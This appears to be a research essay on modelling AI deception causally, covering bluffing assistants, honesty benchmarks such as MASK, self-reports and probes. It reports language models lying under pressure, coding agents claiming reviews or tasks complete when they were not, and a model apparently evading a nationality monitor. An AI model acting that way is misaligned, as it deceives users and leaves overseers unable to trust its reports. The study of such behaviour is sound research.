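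However, the assistant's belief follows the fact whenever its statement responds to the fact, so it can never make an honest mistake. Starace and colleagues restate the general result that an agent holds no false beliefs about propositions it directly observes. If B can be φ, not φ or neither, X, M and B have twelve combinations. The four in which the belief contradicts the fact are impossible, which rules out both kinds of honest mistake and both kinds of accidental truth.

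### The assistant that always says yes

Constant policies raise a different problem. An assistant that inspects the brakes, finds that they fail and says "they work" because it always says so seems to know that they fail. By the behavioural definition, however, it has no belief about them. It acts as though it had seen working brakes, but also as though it had seen failing ones, so it meets the first half of the definition for both φ and its opposite, and the second half for neither. Starace and colleagues call its belief unidentifiable, which is more cautious than saying that it has none.

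The difference between not believing a statement and believing it false matters because bluffing is often the best policy. The selling assistant that received a reward of 1 whenever a customer believed the brakes worked did best by always saying that they work. It counts as a deceiver under the three-part definition, which requires only that the speaker not believe φ, but it never lies under a definition of lying that requires the speaker to believe the opposite of what it says.

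Small changes to the definition's wording can also exclude the bluffer. When Starace and colleagues adapt the definition to algorithms, they require that the algorithm not operate as though φ is true, and add that "its behavior would differ if φ were actually true". A program that always says "they work" would behave the same whether or not φ were true, so this version, read literally, exempts the most obvious kind of deceptive sales software. The original condition, that the speaker does not believe φ, covers it.

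### Putting words in the speaker's mouth

Suppose an investigator wants to separate the effect of the assistant's words from the effect of its belief. She writes its reply herself, making it "they work" for every car, so the statement no longer responds to anything. If she reads the belief from what the assistant does under these conditions, even the truthful assistant counts as believing neither φ nor its opposite. She cannot change the statement and keep the belief, because the belief consisted in the response she removed.

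She can change the belief and keep the statement, but only by changing what the assistant would have said about another car. If the brakes work and an always-yes assistant becomes a truthful one, it goes from having no belief to believing φ. This is strange because the conversation about this car stays the same.

The investigator could instead read the belief from the policy the assistant had before she interfered. If she forces a truthful assistant to say "they work" about failing brakes, this method still correctly attributes to the assistant the belief that they fail. But the method requires the speaker to have had a responsive policy originally, so it doesn't help with the bluffer.

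### Weak or strong?

The sender in the war game is a bluffer of this kind, since it defends whether it is strong or weak. A weak sender has seen that it is weak, so one would naturally say that it does not believe it is strong. Under the behavioural definition, it does not believe it is strong because it would have defended in either case. For the same reason, the definition implies that it does not believe it is weak.

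This explains the apparent slip by Sahbane and colleagues, who wrote "weak" where their argument needs "strong". Under their definition, both the printed sentence and the one their argument needs are true. If the sender were honest and retreated when weak, it would believe that it is weak, so the printed sentence would be false, but the one their argument needs would still be true.

The requirement that the sender not believe φ never affects the result in this game. The proposition φ, "the sender is strong", is false only when the sender is weak, and a sender that sees that it is weak can't believe that it is strong under any policy. Once the deception-checking algorithm has found that φ is false, it therefore doesn't need to check the sender's belief separately. The requirement is there to excuse honest mistakes, which can't happen here because the sender sees whether it is strong.

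### Evidence between the fact and the speaker

The obvious way to allow mistakes is to let the assistant see only an inspection report, not the brakes themselves. Let E be 1 if the report passes the brakes and 0 if it fails them. Suppose the assistant takes reports at face value, so it reacts to a pass as it would to seeing working brakes. The table (own working) shows what the two responsive policies produce.

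| Brakes | Report | Truthful assistant | Inverted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Pass | "They work": honest truth | "They fail": lie |
| Work | Fail | "They fail": honest mistake | "They work": intended lie, but true |
| Fail | Pass | "They work": honest mistake | "They fail": intended lie, but true |
| Fail | Fail | "They fail": honest truth | "They work": lie |

All eight combinations of assertion, belief and fact are possible again. If one report in ten is wrong, the truthful assistant makes an honest mistake about one car in ten, and the inverted one accidentally tells the truth just as often. The brakes, the report and the statement can take every combination of values, and belief needs no node of its own because the report and the policy determine it. Changing what the assistant believes now means changing the report. In the war game, an unreliable count of the sender's own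 troops would have the same effect. A sender that defends only when the count is high could then honestly believe that it is strong when it is weak, so the requirement that the sender not believe φ would no longer be redundant.

The assumption that the assistant takes reports at face value matters. If four in ten reports were wrong, a careful assistant might say "they probably work" after a report that the brakes passed, but "they work" if it had seen the brakes itself. It would then not be acting as though it had observed φ, so by the definition it would not believe φ. That seems fair, but it means that a speaker can be mistaken only if it commits to a claim.

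The evidence variable does not make a bluffer's belief identifiable, because a bluffer says "they work" whatever the report shows. Even with this variable, setting an assistant's reply from outside removes the response from which its belief is read.

### A bet on the side

For those problems, the assistant needs another action besides its statement. Suppose that after talking to the customer, it places a private bet on whether the brakes work and wins 1 if it is right. It also earns a commission of 2 whenever it says "they work", because the customer then buys. Half of the cars have working brakes, and nine in ten reports are right (own working).

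| Policy | Average commission | Average from the bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "they work", bets with the report | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Always says "they work", always bets that they work | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Says what the report shows, bets with the report | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The most profitable policy is to tell every customer that the brakes work and to bet according to the report. The bet responds to the evidence although the statement doesn't, so the assistant has a belief again. When the report fails the brakes, the assistant believes that they don't work and says that they do, which is a lie. If the investigator writes the reply for the assistant, the bet still follows the report. The statement and the bet, from which she reads the belief, can be set separately, and all sixteen combinations of brakes, report, statement and bet are possible.

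| The speaker's situation | Can it be honestly mistaken? | Does a bluffer have a belief? | Does the belief survive a forced statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the fact, only speaks | No | No | No |
| Sees a report, only speaks | Yes | No | No |
| Sees the fact, speaks and bets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sees a report, speaks and bets | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bet has to be private. Suppose the customer can see it and won't buy if the assistant bets against the brakes. After a failing report, betting against the brakes earns 0.9 on average but loses the sale, while betting on them earns 0.1 and saves the commission of 2. The assistant will therefore always bet that the brakes work, and the bet will no longer show what it believes. The evaluator must also know that the assistant wants to win the bet, because with a stake of zero it could bet either way.

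### Asking a language model twice

In an ordinary chat, a language model can't place a bet or do anything else except make statements, as Google DeepMind researchers point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The best evidence that people are lying is that they act against what they say, but if a model says one thing and later the opposite, it isn't obvious which it believes. Most experimenters deal with this by asking again in a situation where the model has no evident reason to lie, and treating that answer as its belief.

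MASK is the largest test of this kind discussed here. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%" (it was 11.4%), and a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives the model a reason to state something false. Ren and colleagues then ask the model the question three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model judges which answer to the proposition each reply commits the model to, and a program compares these answers. MASK records "no belief" if the neutral answers conflict or the model doesn't know, and an evasion if the model dodges the question under pressure.

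In a table of ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, and no model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those with more training compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60), a pattern that a count of true statements would hide.

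Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand to check the judge, and its final verdicts matched theirs in 86.4% of them. With that much disagreement, a gap like the one between GPT-4o at 44.5% and GPT-4.5 Preview at 43.5% is no evidence of which model is more honest.

Ren and colleagues define their honesty score as 1 minus the share of examples on which a model lies. By their definition, a model can't lie where it has no consistent belief, so the score counts an absent belief as an honest answer (own working). A model that lies on 40% of the examples where it has a consistent belief scores 60% if it has such beliefs on every example, but 80% if it has them on only half. For some analyses, Ren and colleagues leave out the examples without a consistent belief, which gives a better score for comparing a weak model with a strong one. They also found that larger models pass the consistency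 checks more often, so honesty scores may fall with size partly because larger models have more beliefs to contradict.

According to the summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the six types of example in the MASK benchmark gives the model the relevant facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else. The evaluator does not ask what the model believes, but assumes that it believes the facts in the prompt. In the car example, the evaluator would give the assistant the inspection report and assume that the assistant believes it.

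### Asking an easier question

The method depends on the model answering neutral prompts honestly. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report that reuses the MASK design, these prompts are meant to make the model "display its true knowledge". Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, reject this premise because a model might deceive even when nobody has given it a reason to.

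Wu and colleagues use puzzles. A prompt lists which of 3 to 80 invented people can contact which others, and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. In some puzzles one link is missing, so the right answer is no. The model then gets a follow-up question in the same conversation about a shorter stretch of the chain with the same gap. Wu and colleagues take the answer to the long question as what the model expresses and the answer to the short one as what it believes. They borrow the idea from psychology, where simple questions are more likely than complex ones to bring out what people really think.

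Their "deceptive behavior" score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. Their "deceptive intention" score compares a model's accuracy on complete and broken chains, and is zero if the two are equal. They also ask every question in a reversed form to cancel out any bias toward answering "yes". They tested 16 models on 1,000 puzzles of each type and length. For most models, both scores rose with chain length. Strong models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro began to contradict themselves in this way at 20 people, while phi-4, a weaker model, began at 5.

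Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is enough alone, since a model that guesses on hard questions will also contradict itself. They count high values of both as strong evidence of deception, which seems too generous, because a model that merely loses track of long chains can also score high on both (own working). Such a model might always get the short question right but find the gap in a long broken chain only half of the time, and otherwise assume that the chain is complete. It would be right about every complete chain and half of the broken ones, so its behaviour score would be 0.5 and its intention score log 2, or about 0.69. Reversing the question would change neither score, because the model's errors depend on whether the chain is broken, not on how the question is worded.

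The timing is also a problem, because the model answers the short question after the long one and may notice the missing link only when the short question draws attention to it. In that case its later belief contradicts its earlier statement, even though it never said anything it believed to be false. As with the coin that somebody turns over after the report, a causal model of this experiment needs a separate belief variable for each time.

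| Test | What stands for the belief | When the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, most examples | Neutral answers, if they are consistent | In reply to prompts without the pressure |
| Ren and colleagues, supplied facts | The facts in the prompt | Never |
| KnownLieBench | A correct neutral answer about what the customer is owed | Before the customer conversation |
| Wu and colleagues | The answer to a shorter question | Later in the same conversation |

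### Another statement by the same model

Except where the evaluator supplies the facts, each of these measures is another statement by the model whose honesty is in question, though that doesn't make them worthless. A model can give the neutral answer without the answer under pressure, and vice versa, so a causal model can treat them as separate variables. The neutral answer is a second decision, like the bet, but with no stake. What the evaluator learns from comparing the two answers depends on whether the neutral answer matches the model's belief under pressure.

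Repeating the question doesn't settle that. Three identical answers show that the model is consistent, but the behavioural definition also requires that it would have answered differently if the fact had been different. A model that had picked up a stock phrase about poverty would repeat it three times. The indirect questions are a better test, because the phrase alone would not be enough to answer questions about related details. If the evaluator supplied the facts herself, she could test this directly by changing them.

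Google DeepMind's researchers raise several objections to inferring a model's belief from its neutral answer. One is that a prompt can change what the model believes. They told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain instruction may alter the model's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, but a test that compared it with Gemini's usual answer would record it as a lie.

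The evaluator wants the pressure prompt to change the model's reasons for speaking without changing its beliefs, but the prompt may change either or both. For this reason, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim new evidence for the false answer. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered under pressure, whether its answers had been honest, in a follow-up designed to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had labelled honest or a lie. If the pressure prompts had often changed GPT-4o's beliefs, it would probably have defended more of the answers labelled as lies, so the result is some evidence that the prompts usually left its beliefs unchanged.

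It is weaker evidence against the objection that the model is acting a part. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are safe, although the prompt says there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and gave its word that the documents were safe. An actor will agree offstage that his lines were false, as GPT-4o did, but he hasn't lied to anybody. If the reply is a performance, it contains no assertion to put in the table of eight combinations.

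The researchers asked several Google models whether the MASK prompts looked like prompts from real use. All except Gemma, a smaller open model, rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than control prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that a MASK prompt came from an AI safety researcher. The researchers concede that asking the question may have made the models suspicious.

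A model may also say something false because it thinks it has been told to. In another experiment, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a single-letter reply, and added that a right answer would help him build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that the answer was meant to obstruct him. The letter contradicts what the model would say if asked neutrally, but a model trying to fool the user would not have added the explanation.

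Asking the same question in different ways is often enough to find out what a model believes when it has no reason to hide it. But a model that is sustaining a deception will also give consistent false answers to the follow-up questions, so the evaluator has to go back to inferring its belief from other contexts. This is the case that worries safety researchers most.

### Wants and beliefs together

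A more general objection underlies these. People work out what an agent believes from what it does and what it wants. Animals' wants are fairly easy to guess, so people can infer a good deal about their beliefs from their actions. With language models, the researchers argue, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain. An assistant that says "they work" after a failing report may believe the report and want the sale, or it may distrust the report and want to be helpful. The bet distinguished these cases only because the assistant was assumed to want the money, and nobody knows whether a language model wants to win a bet.

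The researchers suggest looking at beliefs that affect more than what a model asserts. They mention models that other researchers trained to hold some belief about the user, such as the user's gender, and not to reveal it. The belief still shows in how such a model treats the user. They also see promise in agents that use tools, since an agent's actions can contradict its words. (Reading a belief from a network's internal activations, or asking the model to say "I believe that the brakes work", raises problems of its own.)

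An evaluator of the sales assistant could combine the evidence variable with the second decision (own example). She writes the inspection report, so she knows the evidence and can change it. Besides talking to the customer, the assistant can send the garage repair orders that the customer doesn't see. She runs the sale once with a passing report and once with a failing one. Suppose the assistant tells both customers that the brakes work, but orders a repair only after the failing report. Since only the orders changed with the report, she has reason to say that in the second run the assistant believed the brakes didn't work and told the customer they did.

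She could still be wrong. A model that believes the whole scene is fictional may send a repair order as part of the fiction. And if the assistant expects someone to compare its orders with its conversations, it has a reason not to order the repair, just as it had a reason to bet on the brakes when the customer was watching.

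## Statements the speaker makes about itself

If a spy says "the mine is to the east", anyone can check the claim by looking for the mine. If he says "I believe the mine is to the east", the claim is about his belief, and finding the mine in the west does not refute it. The two sentences often serve the same purpose, but variables that work for modeling the first do not always work for the second.

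### "I believe the mine is to the east"

Suppose the mine is either east or west, and the spy always has an opinion about which. Let F be 1 if the fact he asserts holds, B be 1 if he believes the mine is east, and M be 1 if he makes the statement about the east and 0 if he makes the same statement about the west. If he claims that the mine is east, F is the mine's position, and all eight combinations are possible, as they were for the brakes. If he claims that he believes the mine is east, F and B are the same variable, so they can't be set separately (own working).

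| F: fact asserted | B: believes east | M: says so | "The mine is to the east" | "I believe the mine is to the east" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible: sincere and true |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Possible | Possible: insincere and false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Possible | No: F and B are the same belief |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Possible | No: F and B are the same belief |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Possible | No: F and B are the same belief |
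| 0 | 1 | 0 | Possible | No: F and B are the same belief |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Possible | Possible: insincere and false |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible: sincere and true |

This failure is more basic than that of the variable for whether a message is false. That variable could take any value alongside either the message or the fact alone, but here some values of F and B exclude each other even without M. An investigator may want to know what would have happened if the claim had been false and the spy had still believed it. In the first case the investigator can move the mine, but in the second no change could make the claim false while the spy still believes it.

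In the four remaining rows, every sincere statement is true and every insincere one is false, so a count of false statements would also be a count of lies. But the evaluator can no longer check the statement against a map.

When a spy tells a captain "I believe the mine is to the east", the statement is about the spy's belief, but the mine's position still belongs in the model because the captain cares about it. The captain will steer west. If the spy is sincere but mistaken, he has told the truth and the captain hits the mine. Position, belief and statement can take all eight combinations. The proposition asserted is "B = 1", where B is the spy's belief, so it needs no node of its own.

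By the behavioural definition, a spy who bluffs by saying the same thing wherever the mine is, and does nothing else, has no belief about where it is. So if he always says "I believe the mine is to the east", he is always wrong, whereas "the mine is to the east" would be true whenever the mine happened to be there (own working).

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A defender of three variables can reply that the spy may be wrong about what he believes. The third variable, S, is 1 if he believes that he believes the mine is east. The statement "I believe the mine is to the east" has a fact (B), a belief about that fact (S) and an utterance (M). If the three can vary separately, the table for ordinary statements also applies to this one, including the rows for honest mistakes.

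The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, whose therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him because she trusts him, but she in fact trusts her mother. If she says "I distrust my mother", she is sincere but mistaken about herself.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker holds that this can't be the normal case. On his view, when a rational person with the relevant concepts believes something, that belief partly constitutes the belief that he has it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out one of his arguments. Suppose that George is rational but has no inner awareness of what he believes. Shoemaker argues that George's rationality would be enough to show him that it is improper to say "It's raining but I don't believe it is", so he wouldn't give himself away by saying it. If nothing George says or does distinguishes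 him from someone who knows his own beliefs, it is hard to see what he lacks. Annalisa Coliva reverses the relation and holds that taking oneself to believe something can constitute believing it.

| B: believes east | S: believes that he believes it | If errors like Kate's are possible | Shoemaker, for a rational speaker | Coliva, where her relation holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
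| 1 | 0 | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible | Possible |

By this report's own calculation, each impossible pair of values rules out two of the eight combinations of B, S and M. If both views hold, S always has the same value as B.

Gareth Evans's observation is weaker than these views, though it is sometimes grouped with them. A person asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war considers the same evidence as he would if asked whether there will be one. This explains why B and S usually agree. But it describes how people find out what they believe, and that process can go wrong, as it did when Kate asked her therapist instead.

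The case for a third variable seems stronger the more likely the speaker is to be irrational. Shoemaker's condition is that the speaker is rational, and an intervention could change that. The cell he rules out is therefore empty only when the speaker's rationality is held fixed. A modeller whose agents are rational by definition has to leave that cell empty, but a trained language model is not guaranteed to be rational.

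S also has to be measured from some behaviour. The sales assistant revealed its belief about the brakes through a private bet. It could make a second private bet about how it will place the first after a given inspection report (own example). If it predicts that it will bet on the brakes and then bets against them, it was wrong about its own belief. The statement and the two bets are separate acts, so all eight combinations are possible.

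### Promises and plans

"I will retreat" is also about the speaker, but it asserts a later act. The risk here is using one variable for things that happen at different times. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a camper goes on a June trip only if there is no fire, and the trip then causes one. If a single variable F represents fire, and C = 1 if he goes, the equations C = 1 − F and F = C give F = 1 − F, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

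A variable with three values (no fire, a fire in May, a fire in June) does give the equations a solution, but they imply that someone who started a fire in June would thereby send the camper on his trip. Halpern and Hitchcock's own version has a variable for each month:

- C = 1 − F₁
- F₂ = C × (1 − F₁)

If the forest doesn't burn in May, he goes and it burns in June. If it does burn in May, he stays at home. Setting F₂ from outside changes nothing earlier, and only the state of the forest in May affects his plans.

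A general's announcements can produce the same loop (own working). Each morning he honestly tells the enemy whether he plans to retreat. If he says he will retreat, they relax and he can stay. If he says he will stay, they bring up artillery and drive him out. If a single variable R represents both his plan and his action, the announcement is M = R and the outcome is R = 1 − M, so again R = 1 − R. The model needs separate variables, P for his plan in the morning and A for what he does in the evening. Then M = P and A = 1 − M, so each announcement is sincere but turns out false.

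Plan, announcement and act can take all eight combinations. These are the four in which he says "I will retreat".

| Plans to retreat | Retreats | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | He meant it and did it |
| Yes | No | He meant it, and the enemy's reaction changed his mind |
| No | Yes | He was lying, but a surprise attack drove him out |
| No | No | He was lying, and stayed |

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* counts a lie whenever the act differs from the announcement. An evaluation that does this would count the second row as a lie and miss the third. To separate the two rows, it would need evidence of what the general planned when he spoke, such as orders he had already sent to his supply wagons.

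"I intend to retreat" is a claim about the speaker's plan, not about the retreat itself. As with "I believe", the fact that would make the claim true is the speaker's own state, so the two are one variable.

### Statements that make themselves true

Some statements bring about what they assert. Suppose an analyst predicts on Monday that a share will fall, investors sell because of his forecast, and the price drops from 100 to 80 by Friday (own example). Normally the price falls if and only if he makes the forecast. But a large buyer could hold the price at 100 after the forecast, and a factory fire could lower it without a forecast. The forecast and the fall are separate events connected by a causal process, so all four combinations are possible.

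Such a forecast can mislead without being false. If the analyst has sold ten borrowed shares at 100 and buys them back at 80, he makes 200. He believed his forecast, because he knew it would lower the price, and it came true, so he has not deceived anyone about the price. But if investors sold because they took the forecast to mean that the company was failing, he may have deceived them about the company. An evaluator who checked only the forecast itself would find nothing wrong.

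Other statements are true because the speaker makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that a speaker can promise to meet someone by saying "I promise to meet you tomorrow", but can't lose ten pounds by saying he is losing them. "I am now writing to you", in a letter, is a purer case, since nobody can write that to someone without writing to them. The table is this report's own work.

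| Sentence | Could someone utter it without its being so? | Could it be so without the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| "The share will fall" | Yes: a buyer supports the price | Yes: a factory burns down |
| "I promise to meet you" | Only if the promise misfires | Yes: he promises in other words |
| "I am now writing to you" | No | Yes: the letter says something else |

The meaning of the third sentence alone rules out one combination of values, as it did with Martha's loud "hello". Whether a promise can vary separately from the words depends on what the utterance variable records. A man who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep has promised nothing, and nobody can name a ship without the authority to do so. If the variable records only the words, all four combinations of words and promise are possible. If it records a serious utterance by someone in a position to promise,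 then saying "I promise" and promising are the same act, and the model has two variables for it. J. L. Austin, who began the study of such utterances, denied that they are statements. If he is right, there is no asserted fact to put in the model.

Someone can make a promise without intending to keep it, so the sentence "I promise to retreat" can be true even when the speaker is deceiving his listener, who wrongly believes that he intends to retreat. If he promises on Monday and the listener releases him on Wednesday, he did make the promise but is no longer bound by it. A model therefore needs one variable for whether he promised and another for whether the promise still binds him.

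AI agents often write sentences like "I am now running the tests." This has the same form as "I am now writing to you," but it can be false, because an agent can write it without running any tests.

### Confidence and reasons

An AI system's statements about itself fall into several of these classes, and researchers who measure their accuracy have to choose what to compare them with. "I am 90% sure" could be a claim about the model's own state, like "I believe", or a forecast that the answer is right. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, take the second reading and compare stated confidence with whether the answer is correct. They asked two model families the same 100 trivia questions. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (the AUROC) was 0.956 for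 one family and 0.937 for the other, where guessing gives 0.5.

The two models made only nine and eight errors, so changing the confidence attached to a single error could change a score by more than 0.1 (own working). When Meyer and colleagues asked again for confidence in the same answers, using equivalent wording, the stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If stated confidence reports an inner state, either the state or the report changed with the wording, and the experiment can't show which.

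The statement "I recommended this car because it is safe" is true only if the recommendation depended on the car's safety, so its truth depends on an equation in the causal model rather than the value of a variable. To change whether it is true, an experimenter would have to change how the assistant chooses, for example by paying it a commission on one model of car, and the assistant could still give the same reason.

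People are often wrong about themselves. In a study that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, subjects said they preferred a product because of its quality, although the products were identical and its position on display had apparently determined their choice. Wilson later accepted that this work concerned the unconscious sources of decisions and didn't show that people are wrong about their current states.

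An experimenter can set the internal fact that a language model is asked to report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers either intervened on a model's internal computation or only pretended to, then asked the model whether anything had changed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of eight models, the yes-or-no answer scored exactly 0.500, as it would if the model always gave the same reply. The model's confidence in its answer scored 0.647, so the confidence contained a little information that the answer did not.

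### Ability and future behaviour

Statements about ability are closer to "I will retreat", since they are tested later. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, use success on the task as the fact that determines whether the statement is true. Every model they tested was overconfident, and several became more so as they worked through multi-step tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success on computer tasks before acting. The average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Models also sometimes deny abilities that they plainly show in other contexts, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* mentions.

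In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how they would behave and checked whether the predictions rose and fell with the models' real rates of behavior. The fact each prediction is about is a measured rate. In the sycophancy test, for instance, this is how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, measured separately for each school or university subject. The study used nine evaluations and twelve model entries (three models appear twice, with and without extra reasoning).

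| What they asked | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |

A model's account of itself was no more accurate than a general theory of AI assistants. But on six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower than a generic agent's. This could be ignorance or a lie, and Blandfort and Pawar say their experiments can't fully distinguish the two. The experiments measured what the models said and did, but not what they believed. The result on accuracy also seems to conflict with an earlier finding, cited in *Don't Ask* (2026), that a model predicts its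 own behavior in hypothetical cases better than another model trained on its answers. Blandfort and Pawar's task is harder, though, because they ask for rates across many situations rather than a property of one reply.

Researchers trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of the rates, but the training also changed the behaviour. If a causal model has only one variable for "how the model behaves", this creates a loop, because the behaviour determines the training and the training determines the behaviour. Using separate variables for behaviour before and after training removes the loop. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives in to 40% of objections, learns to say "40%", and after training gives in to 25%. Its report is right about its behaviour before training but wrong about its behaviour afterwards, which is what a user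 would care about.

### Completed work

A statement such as "I have reviewed every file" is about a past act, and the act and the report can vary independently. *MCAIR* (2026) bases its definition on this and uses two yes-or-no judgments. The first is whether the agent's recorded actions support the claim that it completed the task, and the second is whether the agent claims completion in its final report. All four combinations are possible, including one in which the agent finishes the task but doesn't report finishing it.

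The choice of fact matters because "done" can refer to the agent's acts or to their result. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". The agent had performed these acts, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the contributor's request remained unfinished.

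Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked agents' reports of their work against what the agents had done. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and ran each job 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs. All the files fitted within each model's context window. A program searched the record of each run for text unique to each file and counted a file as touched if at least one such line appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with that count.

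Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The reports on those incomplete runs divided as follows.

| Report on an incomplete review | All models | Claude Opus 5 | Grok-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a complete review | 52.8% | 59.0% | 9.8% |
| Doesn't mention the gap | 27.5% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Admits the gap | 19.6% | 41.0% | 24.4% |

A test that counted only false statements would rate Grok-4.6 as far more honest than Opus 5, even though Grok-4.6 left users uninformed more often. Smyth and colleagues count both kinds of report as misleading, which gives an overall rate of 80.4%. Their measure is lenient because an agent that touched every file can claim to have read them all in full without being counted as overclaiming, yet 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. However, Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding, mostly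 by trying them on Claude Opus, and they warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files the agents were asked to review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was partial.

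Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid judging intent, and they do not measure belief separately. When an agent works alone, its context records what it opened, so it has the evidence that its claim is false. When it delegates, a subagent may tell it that the review is complete, and it may repeat that claim in good faith. In a further 1,200 runs on six models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to touch every file, but among the reviews that still had gaps, 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model, did not disclose them. Some of these reports may be honest mistakes.

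An evaluator could try to supply the missing variable by pausing a copy of each run just before the report and asking the agent which files it and its subagents had opened (own suggestion). An agent that lists the gaps and then claims a complete review has contradicted itself within minutes. Smyth and colleagues avoided questions outside the task with good reason, because a model that notices a test may behave differently. Asking only the copy would leave the original run undisturbed, but the copy might still guess the purpose of the question.

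## A belief and the network state that carries it

Asking an agent, or a copy of it, what it believes only produces another statement. A researcher who distrusts the answers can try to read the belief from the network's internal computation. But a belief can't change unless something changes in the system that holds it, so a causal model that includes both the belief and the network state behind it will contain impossible combinations of values. Philosophers have argued about such pairs for years, because minds and brains raise the same problem.

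### Activations and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each piece of text, each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, from the numbers the previous layer produced. Researchers call these numbers activations, and they change with the input. The weights, which are learned in training, determine how each layer computes its activations and stay the same from one conversation to another.

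A probe is a separate formula, much smaller than the model, that takes some of the model's activations and returns a guess. To make a truth probe, researchers typically run the model on sentences they know to be true or false, record the activations at one layer, and look for a weighted sum that is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. They can then compute the same sum for new sentences. To make a deception probe, they use honest and deceptive replies as the examples.

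What a probe measures depends on the examples it is fitted to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* mentions a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, and judges that it is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. A probe fitted to that model's wrong answers might learn only to detect the name. Another model learned to assess loan applications under a reward that favoured some nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It began describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor or only picked up a habit of harsh wording, and until we know which, we can't tell whether a deception probe should flag it.

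### A network with two numbers

Real networks have too many activations to tabulate, so this example network (own working) has two, a and b. It is a sales assistant that reads an inspection report on a car. Both a and b are 1 if the report passes the brakes and −1 if it fails them. The assistant tells the customer "they work" if a is above 0. It orders a repair, which the customer doesn't see, if b is below 0. A probe adds a and b. If the sum is above 0, B is 1, which stands for "believes the brakes work".

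In ordinary use the probe is never wrong. But engineers can write other values into a and b while the network is running, which is called steering.

| How the state came about | a | b | Sum | B | Tells the customer | Orders a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing report | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | "They fail" | Yes |
| Passing report, or failing report with 2 added to both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | "They work" | No |
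| Failing report, 4 added to a | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | "They work" | Yes |
| Failing report, 4 added to b | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | "They fail" | No |
| Failing report, 2 added to a and 2 taken from b | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | "They work" | Yes |

Let H be the pair of activations (a, b). H determines their sum, and the sum determines B, so B can't change while H stays the same. Different values of H can give the same B, as the three states with B = 1 show. Of the ten combinations of five states and two values of B, five are impossible because each state allows only one value of B.

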